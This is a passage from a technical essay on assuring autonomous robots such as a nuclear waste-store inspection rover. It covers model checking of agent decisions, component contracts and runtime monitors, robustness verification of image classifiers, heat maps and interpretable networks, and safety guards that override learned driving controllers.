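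The cruise control example links a proof about an agent's beliefs to a proof about how cars move. Loos and colleagues had already used the equations of motion to prove that cars don't collide if each one accelerates only while its distance satisfies a safety formula, and otherwise brakes. Dennis and colleagues gave their agent other aims, such as driving at the speed limit and keeping to the left lane as the UK's Highway Code requires. They then used AJPF to show that it still accelerates and changes lanes only when it believes this is safe. They assume that other software correctly calculates what is safe. If a programmer forgot to include the distance a car covers before it reacts in that calculation, AJPF would return the same result and the car would follow too closely.

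### Joining components with contracts

In a robot with many components, somebody has to show that each one gets from the others what its proof assumes. Luckcuck and colleagues, who first posted their method in 2022 and revised it in August 2026, do this with contracts. A contract consists of an assumption $\mathcal{A}$ about a component's inputs and a guarantee $\mathcal{G}$ about its outputs:

$$\mathcal{A} \Rightarrow \Diamond\,\mathcal{G}$$

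If the inputs satisfy the assumption, the component eventually produces outputs that satisfy the guarantee. When one component feeds another, an engineer has to show that the guarantee of the first implies the assumption of the second. The two contracts then combine into one:

$$\mathcal{A}_1 \Rightarrow \Diamond\,\mathcal{G}_1,\quad \mathcal{G}_1 \Rightarrow \mathcal{A}_2,\quad \mathcal{A}_2 \Rightarrow \Diamond\,\mathcal{G}_2 \quad\text{together give}\quad \mathcal{A}_1 \Rightarrow \Diamond\,\mathcal{G}_2$$

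Similar rules cover a component that feeds several others, one that receives input from several others, and loops. Luckcuck and colleagues apply the rules by hand. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so these contracts can't require a rover to leave a hot aisle within ten seconds. The researchers suggest that developers could add precise timing later.

The waste-store rover is divided into four components: localisation, navigation, the radiation sensor and the agent. The agent receives input from navigation and the sensor, so their guarantees must imply what the agent assumes. The agent assumes only that the radiation status is red, orange or green, which is true by definition because the sensor software can't output anything else. It follows that if the rover has a single position and the radiation reading isn't negative, the agent's guarantee will eventually hold. This result is little more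 than a check that the components fit together. Most of the work goes into showing that each component fulfils its own contract.

The team checked localisation by reading the code, because they would have learned little from experiments in a simulation without sensor noise. For the radiation sensor, they proved by hand that the program labels readings below 120 green, readings from 120 up to 250 orange, and anything higher red.

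In 47 simulated navigation runs, the rover stopped 21.4 cm from its target on average. The tolerance was 25 cm, and the paper concludes that the component meets its contract. But the worst run ended 43 cm away, so this is true of the average and not of every run. The paper also reports a standard deviation of 4 mm, which is impossible when the best run ended 8 cm from the target and the worst 43 cm. The correct figure is probably 4 cm. These problems matter little in a simulation, but a real rover that stops 43 cm from its target could be dangerous next to a drum.

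The agent is where AJPF comes in. Its property language can't express "for every waypoint", so the team wrote one property per waypoint. The property for waypoint 4, with shorter names, is:

$$\Box\big((B\,going(4) \land B\,arrived \land \neg B\,red \land \neg B\,orange \land \neg B\,going(exit)) \Rightarrow \Diamond B\,going(5)\big)$$

This means that whenever the agent believes it was going to waypoint 4 and has arrived, and believes neither that the radiation is dangerous nor that the agent itself is heading for the exit, it will eventually believe it is going to waypoint 5. They also verified that the agent heads for the exit after waypoint 12, and whenever it believes the radiation is red or orange.

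One of the properties was too weak. It required the agent to eventually perform the action "inspect" after reaching a waypoint, but the action doesn't specify which waypoint. A rover that skipped waypoint 4 and inspected waypoint 5 would have satisfied the property for both. The team noticed this and also checked a version based on the agent's belief that it had inspected the waypoint.

A person translates the contracts into AJPF properties, and nothing guarantees that the two match. For example, one formula in the agent's contract requires the agent to inspect any waypoint that it has reached but not yet inspected, and another requires it to leave for the exit whenever the radiation status is red or orange. If the status is already red when the rover arrives at an uninspected waypoint, the formulas, taken literally, require two different commands. The AJPF version avoids this conflict by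 adding the condition that the agent doesn't believe the radiation is dangerous.

The mismatch could cause trouble because the contracts are also used to check the robot while it runs. A tool called VANDA automatically turns each contract's guarantees into a runtime monitor, a small program that reads the messages between components and reports any violation. If a waypoint were uninspected and the status red, the agent's monitor would presumably report a violation whichever command the agent gave. The monitors in this study do not block commands. The team had to make the agent publish its beliefs so that the monitor could read them. The monitors caused almost no delay on average over 30 runs in which the rover found dangerous radiation at waypoint 7 and drove back to the door.

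VANDA monitors only the guarantees. An alarm may therefore come from a software fault or from conditions in the store that violated an unmonitored assumption.

A contract also lets developers replace a component. The team wrote a second version of the agent in Dafny, a language with a built-in theorem prover, and verified it against essentially the same guarantees. The Gwendolen version can run directly on the robot, but a programmer would have to rewrite the Dafny version by hand before it could run there. The team also reviewed 56 published studies on verifying autonomous systems and judged that their approach would work for the systems in 20 of them. It didn't suit another 20, which dealt with swarms and similar distributed systems.

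### Where the tools reached their limits

Some members of the same team had earlier verified a different inspection rover, which drives around a grid and recharges when necessary. Luckcuck and colleagues report that the model checker could not verify the requirements for the rover's route planner on grids larger than 4×4. The earlier team switched to a proof method that works for grids of any size but needed a simplified version of the planner. This potentially made the results less accurate, because the proof no longer applied to the original model.

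Size also limits verification of the waste-store rover. AJPF handles decimal numbers poorly, so the properties refer to numbered waypoints, whereas the real rover uses coordinates. The proof covers this store's 12 waypoints, and a store with 13 would need a new verification run. Dennis and colleagues write that their method's most urgent problem is that it is "very *slow*".

Simplifying a robot's environment for a model checker can also affect the result. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt an experiment in which a robot tries to stop people, played by other small robots, from falling into a hole. In the physical version with two people, the robot saved at least one of them in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. A model checker needs a finite number of states, so the rebuilt version used a 5×5 grid. The model checker AJPF verified that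 the robot always reaches its own target. It couldn't verify that nobody falls into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person.

They then checked a property about the robot's beliefs. If the robot believes that a person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that this person has fallen into the hole. This held for both people, which they hadn't necessarily expected, since a robot can't usually save two people at once. It held because, on this grid, the hole blocked the way to the second person whenever both were in danger, so the robot never had to choose. The proof is correct, but it provides very little information about what the robot would do if it could reach either person and had time for only one.

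### "Why can't you go there?"

Few nuclear inspectors will want to read temporal logic. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022; posted in 2026) describes how an inspector could question the rover in ordinary language. The architecture pairs the BDI agent with an "explainer" and routes all of the robot's information through the two. If an operator asks why the rover went to waypoint C instead of B, the explainer looks up the beliefs and plan behind the choice and answers that the sensors had detected an obstacle on the way to B.

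A question about something the rover hasn't done needs a different method, because no log contains the answer. If the inspector asks "why can't you go to waypoint X?", the explainer passes the agent the instruction to go there as a dry run. The agent evaluates it with its normal rules but doesn't move, and the explainer reports what blocked the instruction. In the paper's example, X is closer to a storage drum than the rover is allowed to go.

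The same can be done by hand with the plan for driving to a waypoint. Suppose the rover has just measured orange radiation and the inspector asks why it can't go to waypoint 8. The plan's guard requires that the agent believe neither "the radiation is red" nor "the radiation is orange". The first isn't on the list of beliefs, but the second is, so the guard fails. The answer is that the agent believes the radiation is orange.

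Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell suggest that inspectors could put such questions to the software in simulation, before anyone connects it to a robot. Each simulated run covers only one situation. If the inspector asks about waypoint 8 when the agent has no beliefs about radiation, nothing stops the plan, and it appears that the rover would go there. The inspector therefore has to think of the dangerous situation and set it up, whereas AJPF checks all the combinations automatically. The three authors had also not yet implemented the architecture, which would require changes to the way the agent reasons.

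### True beliefs and right requirements

All these proofs are about what the agent chooses given its beliefs, so they remain valid even when an image classifier supplies a false belief.

Beliefs can also be wrong when no classifier is involved. The improved check on the rover's inspections relies on the belief "inspected 4", which the agent's plan adds directly after the inspect action without confirming that a reading arrived. AJPF verified that the agent records an inspection of each waypoint it reaches safely, but other evidence is needed to show that the sensor measured anything.

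Model checking also can't establish whether the requirements are the right ones. Under the rover's English requirements, high radiation means red, and the rover should keep inspecting as long as the level isn't high. The agent also leaves at orange, which the team describes as a medium level. Leaving early may well be the better policy, but it doesn't match those requirements. The properties checked with AJPF include leaving at orange, so the proof succeeds without revealing the discrepancy. A rover that measured 150 at waypoint 3 would drive to the exit with nine waypoints uninspected and still satisfy every property checked.

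## Why image classifiers cannot be examined in the same way

Fisher, Dennis and Luckcuck accept that nobody can verify the image classifier that informs the agent's beliefs the way AJPF verifies the agent, but they still want it examined. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, which they wrote with ONR co-authors, asks developers to analyse neural networks "to the extent possible", including by establishing how often a network misclassifies images in the worst case and whether small changes to an image alter the result. How useful this analysis is depends on why the classifier cannot be fully verified.

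### A requirement nobody can write down

Engineers could express what they wanted from the agent in logic. The matching requirement for a classifier that detects people would be:

$$person(x) \Rightarrow f(x) = \text{“person”}$$

Here $x$ is an image, $f(x)$ is the classifier's output for it, and $person(x)$ is true whenever the image shows a person. Anyone can compute $f(x)$ by running the classifier, but nobody has a formula for $person(x)$. To a computer, a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and the formula would have to pick out the lists that show a person. Such a formula could itself serve as the classifier, so the network would be unnecessary.

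Listing the situations the robot might meet doesn't solve the problem either, because no such list is complete. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that even for a motorway, developers of driverless cars might forget cyclists, because cycling there is illegal. A waste store is simpler than a motorway, but a worker could still be kneeling behind a drum or half covered by a plastic sheet.

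The other obstacle is the network itself, which consists of layers of small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on the total, usually after changing any negative total to zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs mostly match the labels on the training images. VGG16, a well-known image classifier, has 138 million adjustable numbers, or parameters. An inspector reading one per second would need more than four years and would find no rule about people. According to the white paper, engineers can sometimes express what a network has learned as clear rules, but in other cases the relationships are too complex. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a report written to advise the regulator, describes the malfunctions of such systems as "mysterious".

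The missing definition is the more serious of these two obstacles. This is clear from networks with readable inputs but unreadable weights. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on an annual contest between verification tools. One of its benchmarks consists of 45 small networks that compute how an aircraft should turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 units, and nobody can read rules from their weights. But each has only five inputs, which describe the aircraft's situation instead of pixels, so engineers can write real requirements. One of them is, roughly, that the network must not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

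In 2026, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and requirement, with a limit of about two minutes for each. They proved the requirement in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. Some of these cases took days when researchers first tried them. So engineers can verify an opaque network if its inputs mean something. Fisher and colleagues' concession is therefore needed for perception, but not for everything a robot learns.

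### What a robustness proof covers

Researchers get around the missing definition by asking for less. They take one image $x$ and require the network to give the same label to every image $x'$ that is almost identical to it:

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x)$$

This property is called local robustness. The left-hand side of the formula means that no colour value differs by more than $\varepsilon$ between the two images. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so $\varepsilon = 8/255$ lets each one change by up to eight steps, which most people would hardly notice. The formula contains no terms for people or drums, so nobody has to define them.

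With 150,528 colour values and up to 17 possible levels for each, nobody can try all the images one by one. Verifiers calculate with ranges instead. A toy classifier with two pixels is enough to show how. Suppose their brightness is 0.6 and 0.4, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The first pixel can then be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7 and the second from 0.3 to 0.5, so the difference $d$ between them lies between 0 and 0.4. The network has two units:

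$$u_1 = \max(0,\,d), \qquad u_2 = \max(0,\,d-0.2)$$

It answers "person" if the following margin is positive:

$$m = 0.1 + u_1 - 2u_2$$

For the original image, $d$ is 0.2 and the margin is 0.3, so the answer is "person". To check whether a small change could alter that, the verifier computes the range of each unit. $u_1$ lies between 0 and 0.4, and $u_2$ between 0 and 0.2. Taken separately, these ranges allow a margin as low as $0.1 + 0 - 0.4 = -0.3$, which would change the answer. But this is a false alarm, because $u_1$ can't be 0 when $u_2$ is 0.2.

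The verifier therefore splits the problem at the point where $u_2$ switches on:

- If $d \le 0.2$, then $u_2 = 0$ and $m = 0.1 + d$, which is at least 0.1.
- If $d \ge 0.2$, then $m = 0.1 + d - 2(d - 0.2) = 0.5 - d$, which is also at least 0.1, because $d$ is at most 0.4.

The margin is positive in both cases, which proves that the answer is "person" for all of the infinitely many images within the allowed range.

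Most of the computation comes from splitting, because every unit that might be on or off can double the number of cases, just as every additional yes/no perception doubled the inputs of the cruise control. The best tools limit the number of cases by using tighter bounds than simple ranges, and they process many cases in parallel on a graphics processor.

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers of the competition, tried this on image classifiers that he had trained specifically to be robust. He gave the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, 10,000 test images per network and up to 1,000 seconds for each image. These are four of his six networks:

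| Images | Network | Allowed change | Correct | Correct and proven robust | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | standard | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | wide | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | standard | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet | standard | 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

CIFAR-10 consists of photographs of only 32 × 32 pixels in ten categories, such as cats and lorries. The network in the top row classified 83.54% of them correctly, but the tool could prove robustness for only 66.04%. The gap of 17.5 percentage points includes the 6.58% of images on which the tool ran out of time. For the remaining 11% or so, it presumably found a tiny change that leads to a wrong label. The wide network was slightly more accurate, but the tool proved robustness for fewer images because it timed out more than twice as often.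 At 8/255, even the plain accuracy was only 57%, whereas ordinary networks not trained for robustness classify well over 90% of the images correctly. If a developer chose the more provable network for a rover, the rover would miss more cuts.

The competition also includes much larger networks, though size alone is a poor guide to progress. VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, appears in 18 cases, and in some of them only a single pixel may change. Two networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, which sort small photographs into 100 categories, are a more useful test. With a limit of 100 seconds per case, the best tool settled 160 of 200 cases, proving robustness in 127 and finding a counterexample in 33. The team that proposed the benchmark had removed the easy images, so the tool would not necessarily settle 80% of ordinary ones. The same team also submitted two vision transformers,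 a newer type of network, but had to cut them down to about 70,000 parameters. They classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

The 2025 and 2026 organisers both call neural network verification an open problem. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes one tool with an additional statistical method that works better on large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

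An assessor who accepts a robustness proof also has to trust the tool that produced it. In a 2026 competition between these tools, the one in fourth place gave 94 answers that were wrong or came without a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. The runner-up, which an AI coding assistant had written over two months, gave none. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require every tool to supply a proof that others can check.

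Even a perfect tool would prove very little about a robot. The benchmark closest to the waste-store rover tests whether a classifier still recognises indoor objects when the camera moves. The best tools settled 99 of its 100 cases, but in these cases the camera moves only about a hundredth of a millimetre or rotates about 0.00025 degrees. A rover that drives over a cable shakes its camera far more. If it stops 10 cm further to the left, nearly every pixel changes, and the proof for the old image doesn't apply to the new one. Its image of the worker behind the drum may not resemble any image that anyone has checked.

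Local robustness also doesn't require the label to be right. A classifier that always answered "no person" would satisfy the formula for every image and every $\varepsilon$. Kaulen's table avoids this problem by counting only images that the network also classifies correctly, but that check requires images that someone has already labelled, which excludes those the rover will see in future.

Some researchers have tried to cover larger and more realistic sets of images. In one benchmark, a second network generates pictures of a road with a car at a chosen distance, and the verifier checks that the distance estimated from the picture matches the chosen one. The best tools settled 20 of 21 cases. The generator supplies the missing definition, because "a car 20 metres away" now means whatever it draws for 20 metres. But the generator is also a trained network, and if it never draws fog, the proof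 does not cover foggy conditions.

The white paper recommends that the safety case for any robot with such a classifier include evidence of robustness. This is reasonable, since a classifier that fails on nearly identical images is unfit for use. But robustness is only a minimum requirement, and a safety case that relied mainly on it would be weak.

### Do heat maps reflect what a network has learned?

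Another approach is to use a heat map, which colours each pixel of an image according to how strongly it influenced the output. If the map highlights the cut in a drum, the cut influenced the output, but the network has not necessarily learned to recognise cuts.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heat maps reflect what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, until none of the trained weights remained. A heat map that reflects what the network has learned should change completely as a result. They also trained networks on images with randomly shuffled labels and compared the heat maps with those of normally trained networks.

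Some methods passed because their output depended on the weights. These included the simplest method, which measures how much the network's output changes when each pixel changes slightly, and a popular one called Grad-CAM. But two others, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced almost the same pictures after the researchers randomised the upper layers of the network. Those pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without any training. They had looked so convincing because the outline of an object is roughly what people expect an explanation to highlight.

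Later researchers criticised the test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that some of the failures were due more to the chosen tasks than to the heat maps. Binder and colleagues (2023) found that maps of noise can score highly on such tests, because noise also changes when the weights do. So the test may fail a useful heat map or pass a wrong one.

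A later study by Adebayo and colleagues, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), is more relevant to a safety assessor. They trained networks to rely on an irrelevant feature of the images, such as a blurred background, and checked whether explanation methods, including heat maps, revealed this reliance. The methods were ineffective when the user didn't already know what to look for, especially if the feature was hard to see. Heat maps also sometimes suggested that a network relied on such a feature when it didn't.

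In a waste store, the irrelevant feature might be a yellow inspection tag. If staff attach tags to damaged drums before anyone photographs them, a network can learn to recognise tags and do very well in tests. An engineer who suspects this can cover the tags and see whether the answers change, but one who doesn't will probably not learn about the problem from a heat map.

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) proves that, for reasonably flexible models, several popular attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model would behave if an input changed. Assessors need to make such inferences when they ask what the classifier would do if the cut were longer or the light dimmer.

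Ward notes in *Interpretability requirements*, part of the University of York's guidance, that one project may need explanations of accidents after they happen, while another can't allow an accident at all and needs to predict what the model will do. A heat map covers a single image. It may give an investigator a useful hint about one missed cut, or give a developer an idea for the next experiment, but it does little to help someone decide whether to let the rover into the store for the first time.

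### Classifiers that are built to be readable

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks developers shouldn't need heat maps. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation added afterwards can't be completely faithful to the model, because if it were, it would be the model itself. She wants developers to build models from the start that people can follow, and she disputes that this necessarily reduces accuracy.

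Her group had already tried this with images. In *This Looks Like That* (2019), Chen, Li and colleagues built a network that compares parts of a new photograph with prototypes, which are typical parts of its training images. It might identify a bird's species because the head looks like the head in one training photograph and the wing looks like the wing in another. The network adds up the similarity scores to choose its answer, so a user can see which comparisons decided it. On a standard collection of 200 bird species, the network was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than an opaque network of the same basic design, and for some designs it was more accurate.

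Koh and colleagues (2020) took a different approach in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their network first predicts features people have named, such as wing colour or beak shape, and then uses only those features to choose the species. On the same collection of birds, their best version was only about two percentage points less accurate than a standard network. A user can also correct a wrong feature and see how the answer changes. For the rover, the features might be "dark line", "flaking paint" and "rust colour". If the network classified a shadow as a cut, a supervisor could see that it had done so because it labelled the shadow a "dark line".

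These results make it harder for a developer to claim that an opaque classifier is "necessary", the white paper's condition for using one. A loss of two or three points matters if each missed person could mean an injury, but developers can measure the loss for their own task instead of assuming that it will be large. They would have to measure it, because these comparisons are several years old, concern birds, and don't show how a readable detector would compare with the best current one in a dim aisle.

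The bigger problem is that such networks are only partly readable. The step from similarities or features to the answer is simple, but a trained network with many parameters still computes the similarities and features. Hoffmann and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that the prototype network could rate two patches as similar when people saw no resemblance, and that ordinary image compression could disrupt its comparisons. Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) found that a network's prediction of a named feature didn't necessarily depend on the part of the image where that feature was.

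Unlike a rule in the agent's program, the classifier's judgement that "this looks like a cut" is a number produced by a calculation that people cannot read. This number is useful for finding mistakes and for rejecting a classifier that relies on inspection tags, but an assessor cannot use it to prove that the classifier recognises every cut. Even if people could read every step of the calculation, they would have no definition of a cut to check it against.

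### Counting the mistakes

Developers can examine the classifier only by showing it many labelled images and counting its mistakes. They have no definition of a person to check it against, so they supply thousands of examples instead.

Suppose a person detector for the rover misses 20 people in 10,000 test images, each of which shows one person. That is a miss rate of only 0.2%, but the camera takes 10 pictures a second, or 36,000 an hour. If a worker is in view the whole time, the detector will miss them 72 times an hour.

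A developer could reply that a single miss does no harm, because a tenth of a second later the rover gets another picture. It would take, say, five misses in a row, or half a second of blindness, to put the worker in danger. If the misses were independent of one another, the probability that five given frames are all misses would be:

$$0.002^5 = 3.2 \times 10^{-14}$$

At 36,000 frames an hour, this would happen about once in 870 million hours, or roughly 100,000 years, which is too rare to concern any regulator.

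The calculation is wrong because the misses aren't independent. Two pictures taken a tenth of a second apart show the same worker in the same posture and the same light. If the detector misses the worker in one of them because they are kneeling in a shadow, it will most likely miss them in the next one too. Suppose that after each miss, there is a 90% chance of missing the next frame as well. The probability for five given frames is then:

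$$0.002 \times 0.9^4 \approx 0.0013$$

This is about 40 billion times higher. The 72 misses an hour would now come in about seven runs averaging 10 frames, and nearly five of those runs would last at least half a second. The 90% is made up, but both calculations use the same test result of 20 misses in 10,000 images. A test on unrelated photographs can't distinguish a detector that fails for half a second every 100,000 years from one that does so every 13 minutes.

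An average can also hide where the mistakes are. If 100 of the 10,000 images show a kneeling worker and all 20 misses are among them, the detector misses 20% of kneeling workers and nobody else. The overall figure of 0.2% would then be badly misleading in a store where people often kneel to read the labels on drums.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes AMLAS, a method that researchers at York developed to deal with such problems. Developers using it start from the hazards of the whole robot and work out what the learned component has to achieve for the robot to be safe. They turn this into measurable requirements for performance and robustness, then into requirements for the data, and only then train the model. They then test the model on separate verification data, check that it still works once it is part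 of the robot, and assemble the evidence from each stage into a safety case.

The most distinctive part of AMLAS is its data requirements. Developers have to justify that their data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For the rover, relevant data would come from stores with the same kind of lighting and drums, taken at the height of the rover's camera. Complete data would include workers who are kneeling, carrying things or partly hidden. Accurate data would be labelled correctly, because if the labellers overlook a person and the classifier does too, its "no person" result is counted as correct. Balanced data would have enough examples of each case, unlike a set with 9,900 pictures of people standing and 100 of people kneeling.

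All of this makes the evidence much better, and an assessor can at least see which situations the developers thought of, but the list of situations is still incomplete. A diagram in ONR's 2021 report shows two defects that even thorough testing doesn't find because they lie between the test cases. An agent can have such defects too, but model checking can search the gaps between an agent's test cases.

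Another benchmark from the 2026 competition shows how much a change of surroundings can matter. Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan trained a compact network to recognise German traffic signs, and it classified 96.45% of the German test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 88.17% on Belgian signs and 81.50% on Chinese signs, even though they had removed all the types of sign that don't exist in Germany. The first figure was correct, but only for German signs. Similarly, a developer who tested the rover's detector in one store and sold it to another would know its accuracy only in the first store.

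The test team can, however, measure runs of misses by recording hours of continuous video in the actual store instead of using 10,000 separate photographs. They can film people kneeling, carrying things and walking behind drums, and time how long each person goes undetected. A five-second gap is much more dangerous than a 0.1-second gap when the rover is moving.

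## The view that an opaque component can be made safe by checking its outputs

A rover whose detector loses sight of a worker for five seconds will hit the worker only if nothing else stops the wheels. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* therefore tells developers to put a governor between a trained classifier and whatever moves the robot.

A bolder view than the white paper's is that a good governor, or guard, removes any need to understand opaque components. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) want a driverless car to tolerate the faults of its learned part on the road. They do not try to verify that part or expect developers to eliminate its faults beforehand.

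The case for this view is strong. An assessor of the waste-store rover mainly wants to know whether it can run into somebody. If a short, verified program can always stop the rover in time, even a very bad network can only make it useless, not dangerous. The program doesn't need a definition of a person, because a rule against driving into anything solid also protects a worker under a plastic sheet. Retraining changes the network in ways nobody can read, but it doesn't change the program or its proof. On this view, an end-to-end policy is as acceptable as a BDI agent, and designers lose the main reason for writing out high-level decisions.

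### From proposal to fallback

One of the white paper's examples is a robot that must not hit a physical barrier. The software adds a buffer zone in front of the barrier, and developers work out its width from the robot's reaction and braking times at full speed. Suppose the rover's top speed is 2 m/s, the guard takes 0.2 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the rover by 1 m/s every second. The rover covers 0.4 m before it starts to brake and $2^2/(2 \times 1) = 2$ m while braking, so the zone must be at least 2.4 m wide. The guard then works like this:

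1. The network proposes a command, such as "ahead at 2 m/s".
2. The guard compares the command with an explicit limit, in this case "no forward movement inside the buffer zone".
3. If the rover is outside the zone, the guard passes the command on unchanged.
4. If the rover is inside the zone, the guard replaces the command with "stop", or with the closest command that the limit allows.
5. If the guard can't establish where the rover is, it puts the rover into a safe state, for instance standing still with the brakes on, until someone has resolved the problem.

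An assessor can check all of this by hand. The white paper adds that the guard may need separate hardware, so that one failed computer can't disable both the guard and the component it checks. A guard acts on violations, whereas the monitors that VANDA generated from the waste-store rover's contracts only reported them.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers have used this idea for decades under the name Simplex architecture. Lui Sha described it in a 2001 article. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant to let engineers test complex new controllers on safety-critical machines and update the software while the machines were running.

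A Simplex system has two controllers and a decision module. The high-performance controller does the job well, but nobody can guarantee that it is safe. The high-assurance controller is simple and verified, but usually does the job less well. The decision module lets the high-performance controller run the machine until it gets close to danger, then switches to the high-assurance controller, and switches back once the machine has recovered.

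The difficult part is choosing when to switch. Suppose a learned autopilot puts an aircraft into a dive. The simple autopilot can pull out from 500 m but not from 100 m, so a decision module that waits until 100 m switches too late. The module therefore depends on a description of the recoverable region, which is the set of states from which the simple controller can still bring the machine back to safety. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that how engineers characterise this region limits how well the module can switch. If they draw the region too small, the module overrides the better controller unnecessarily, and if they draw it too large, the aircraft crashes. Engineers also have to design a new switching rule for each kind of machine, so a proof for the rover does not apply to a drone.

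In aviation this kind of protection is known as runtime assurance. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating safety-critical engineering, traces it from Sha's article to flight control and spacecraft. It also describes guidance from the European and American aviation authorities, and a process standard that the engineering bodies SAE and EUROCAE are developing together. These place learned components inside a development lifecycle with independent verification, so a guard in an aircraft supplements scrutiny of the learned component rather than replacing it. Bansal and colleagues cite the standards for aircraft software and for road vehicles as prohibiting a guard from using unverifiable information from a learned component.

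### A guard for an end-to-end driving model

Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, did use such information. They attached a guard to TransFuser v6, an end-to-end policy that turns camera, lidar and radar data into steering, throttle and brake commands. They did not retrain the model. The guard's five rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians in front of the car, and steering too sharply for the current speed.

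Each rule produces a limit on one control. Most of them start from the highest speed at which the car can still stop in the distance available:

$$v_{stop} = \sqrt{2\,a\,d}, \qquad u_{max} = \frac{v_{stop} - v}{c}$$

Here $a$ is how hard the car can brake, $d$ is the distance to the hazard, $v$ is the car's speed, and $c$ is a constant that converts a speed difference into a command. The command $u$ runs from −1 (full brake) to 1 (full throttle), and the guard clips anything outside that range. Suppose a red light is 18 m away, the car can brake at 4 m/s², and $c$ is 4 m/s. Then $v_{stop}$ is 12 m/s. At 14 m/s, the car's limit is −0.5, so if the model outputs 0.3, a gentle acceleration, the guard replaces it with half braking. At 10 m/s, the limit is 0.5, and the guard leaves the 0.3 unchanged. The guard picks the permitted command closest to the model's output, and where several rules apply,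 it uses the strictest. Afterwards an investigator can see which rule caused the correction.

The team tested the guard in a driving simulator on Fail2Drive, a benchmark with 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair contain the same rare hazard, but one uses familiar objects and the other uses objects whose appearance or arrangement is unfamiliar. The team ran each route three times.

| | Without guard | With guard |
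|---|---|---|
| Clean completion, familiar scenes | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Clean completion, unfamiliar scenes | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Routes with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Routes with a collision with a static object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Routes with a collision with a vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Routes on which the car was too slow | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The last four rows appear to refer to the unfamiliar scenes. The paper's headline figures are a 15% higher success rate and up to 53% fewer collisions. The 15% is a relative increase, and the absolute gain is 10.6 percentage points. The 53% is the drop in pedestrian collisions, which on 300 runs would mean 9 instead of 19. These counts are small, but collisions fell in all three categories, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

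The team took the unguarded model's scores from the benchmark's public leaderboard instead of running the model themselves, so some of the difference could come from the set-up. They also tested only one model, and only in simulation. On a second benchmark, Bench2Drive, which has scenes that the model knows well, the guard reduced the success rate from 99.0% to 94.8%, so about five times as many routes failed. These results suggest that the guard often intervened when it didn't need to, although the paper describes it as inactive when the model is right.

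### When the guard has the same blind spot

The guard adds no learned component of its own, but it gets most of its information from the model. It needs four signals:

- the objects that the model has detected, with their position, type and confidence
- the model's map of the scene from above
- radar returns, which give distance and speed
- the waypoints that the model plans to drive through

The radar returns are the guard's only input that doesn't depend on what the model has learned. In one test the model misclassified a painted wall as open road and accelerated towards it, but the guard braked because solid objects show up on radar whether or not a network recognises them. Radar can't show that a traffic light is red, however, so it can't catch a red light that the model has missed. The red-light rule relies on the model's map, with the model's detections as a backup, and the guard brakes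 less if the model's output is uncertain about whether the light is red.

Even the obstacle rule depends on the model, because an obstacle counts only if it is close to the model's planned waypoints. This prevents the car from braking for every parked vehicle. When the waypoints lead around an obstacle, the guard narrows the strip of road it checks and lets the model continue. If the model then steers differently from its plan, the guard may have been checking the wrong strip. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues acknowledge that their safety argument holds only if perception reports the hazard correctly.

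Bansal and colleagues prove a general version of this problem. In their model, a fault in an early processing step can corrupt the learned detector, but a guard with its own separate input still catches the mistake, so the probability of an unsafe command is zero. If the guard instead takes its input from the same step, that probability becomes $f_1 f_3$, where $f_1$ is the probability that the detector's mistake reaches the planner and $f_3$ is the probability that the fault reaches the guard. If both are one half, the probability of an unsafe command is 25%.

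A calculation with round, invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose the network proposes something unsafe once in 1,000 hours, and the guard misses one unsafe proposal in 1,000. If the two fail independently, an unsafe command reaches the motors at a rate of

$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-6} \text{ per hour,}$$

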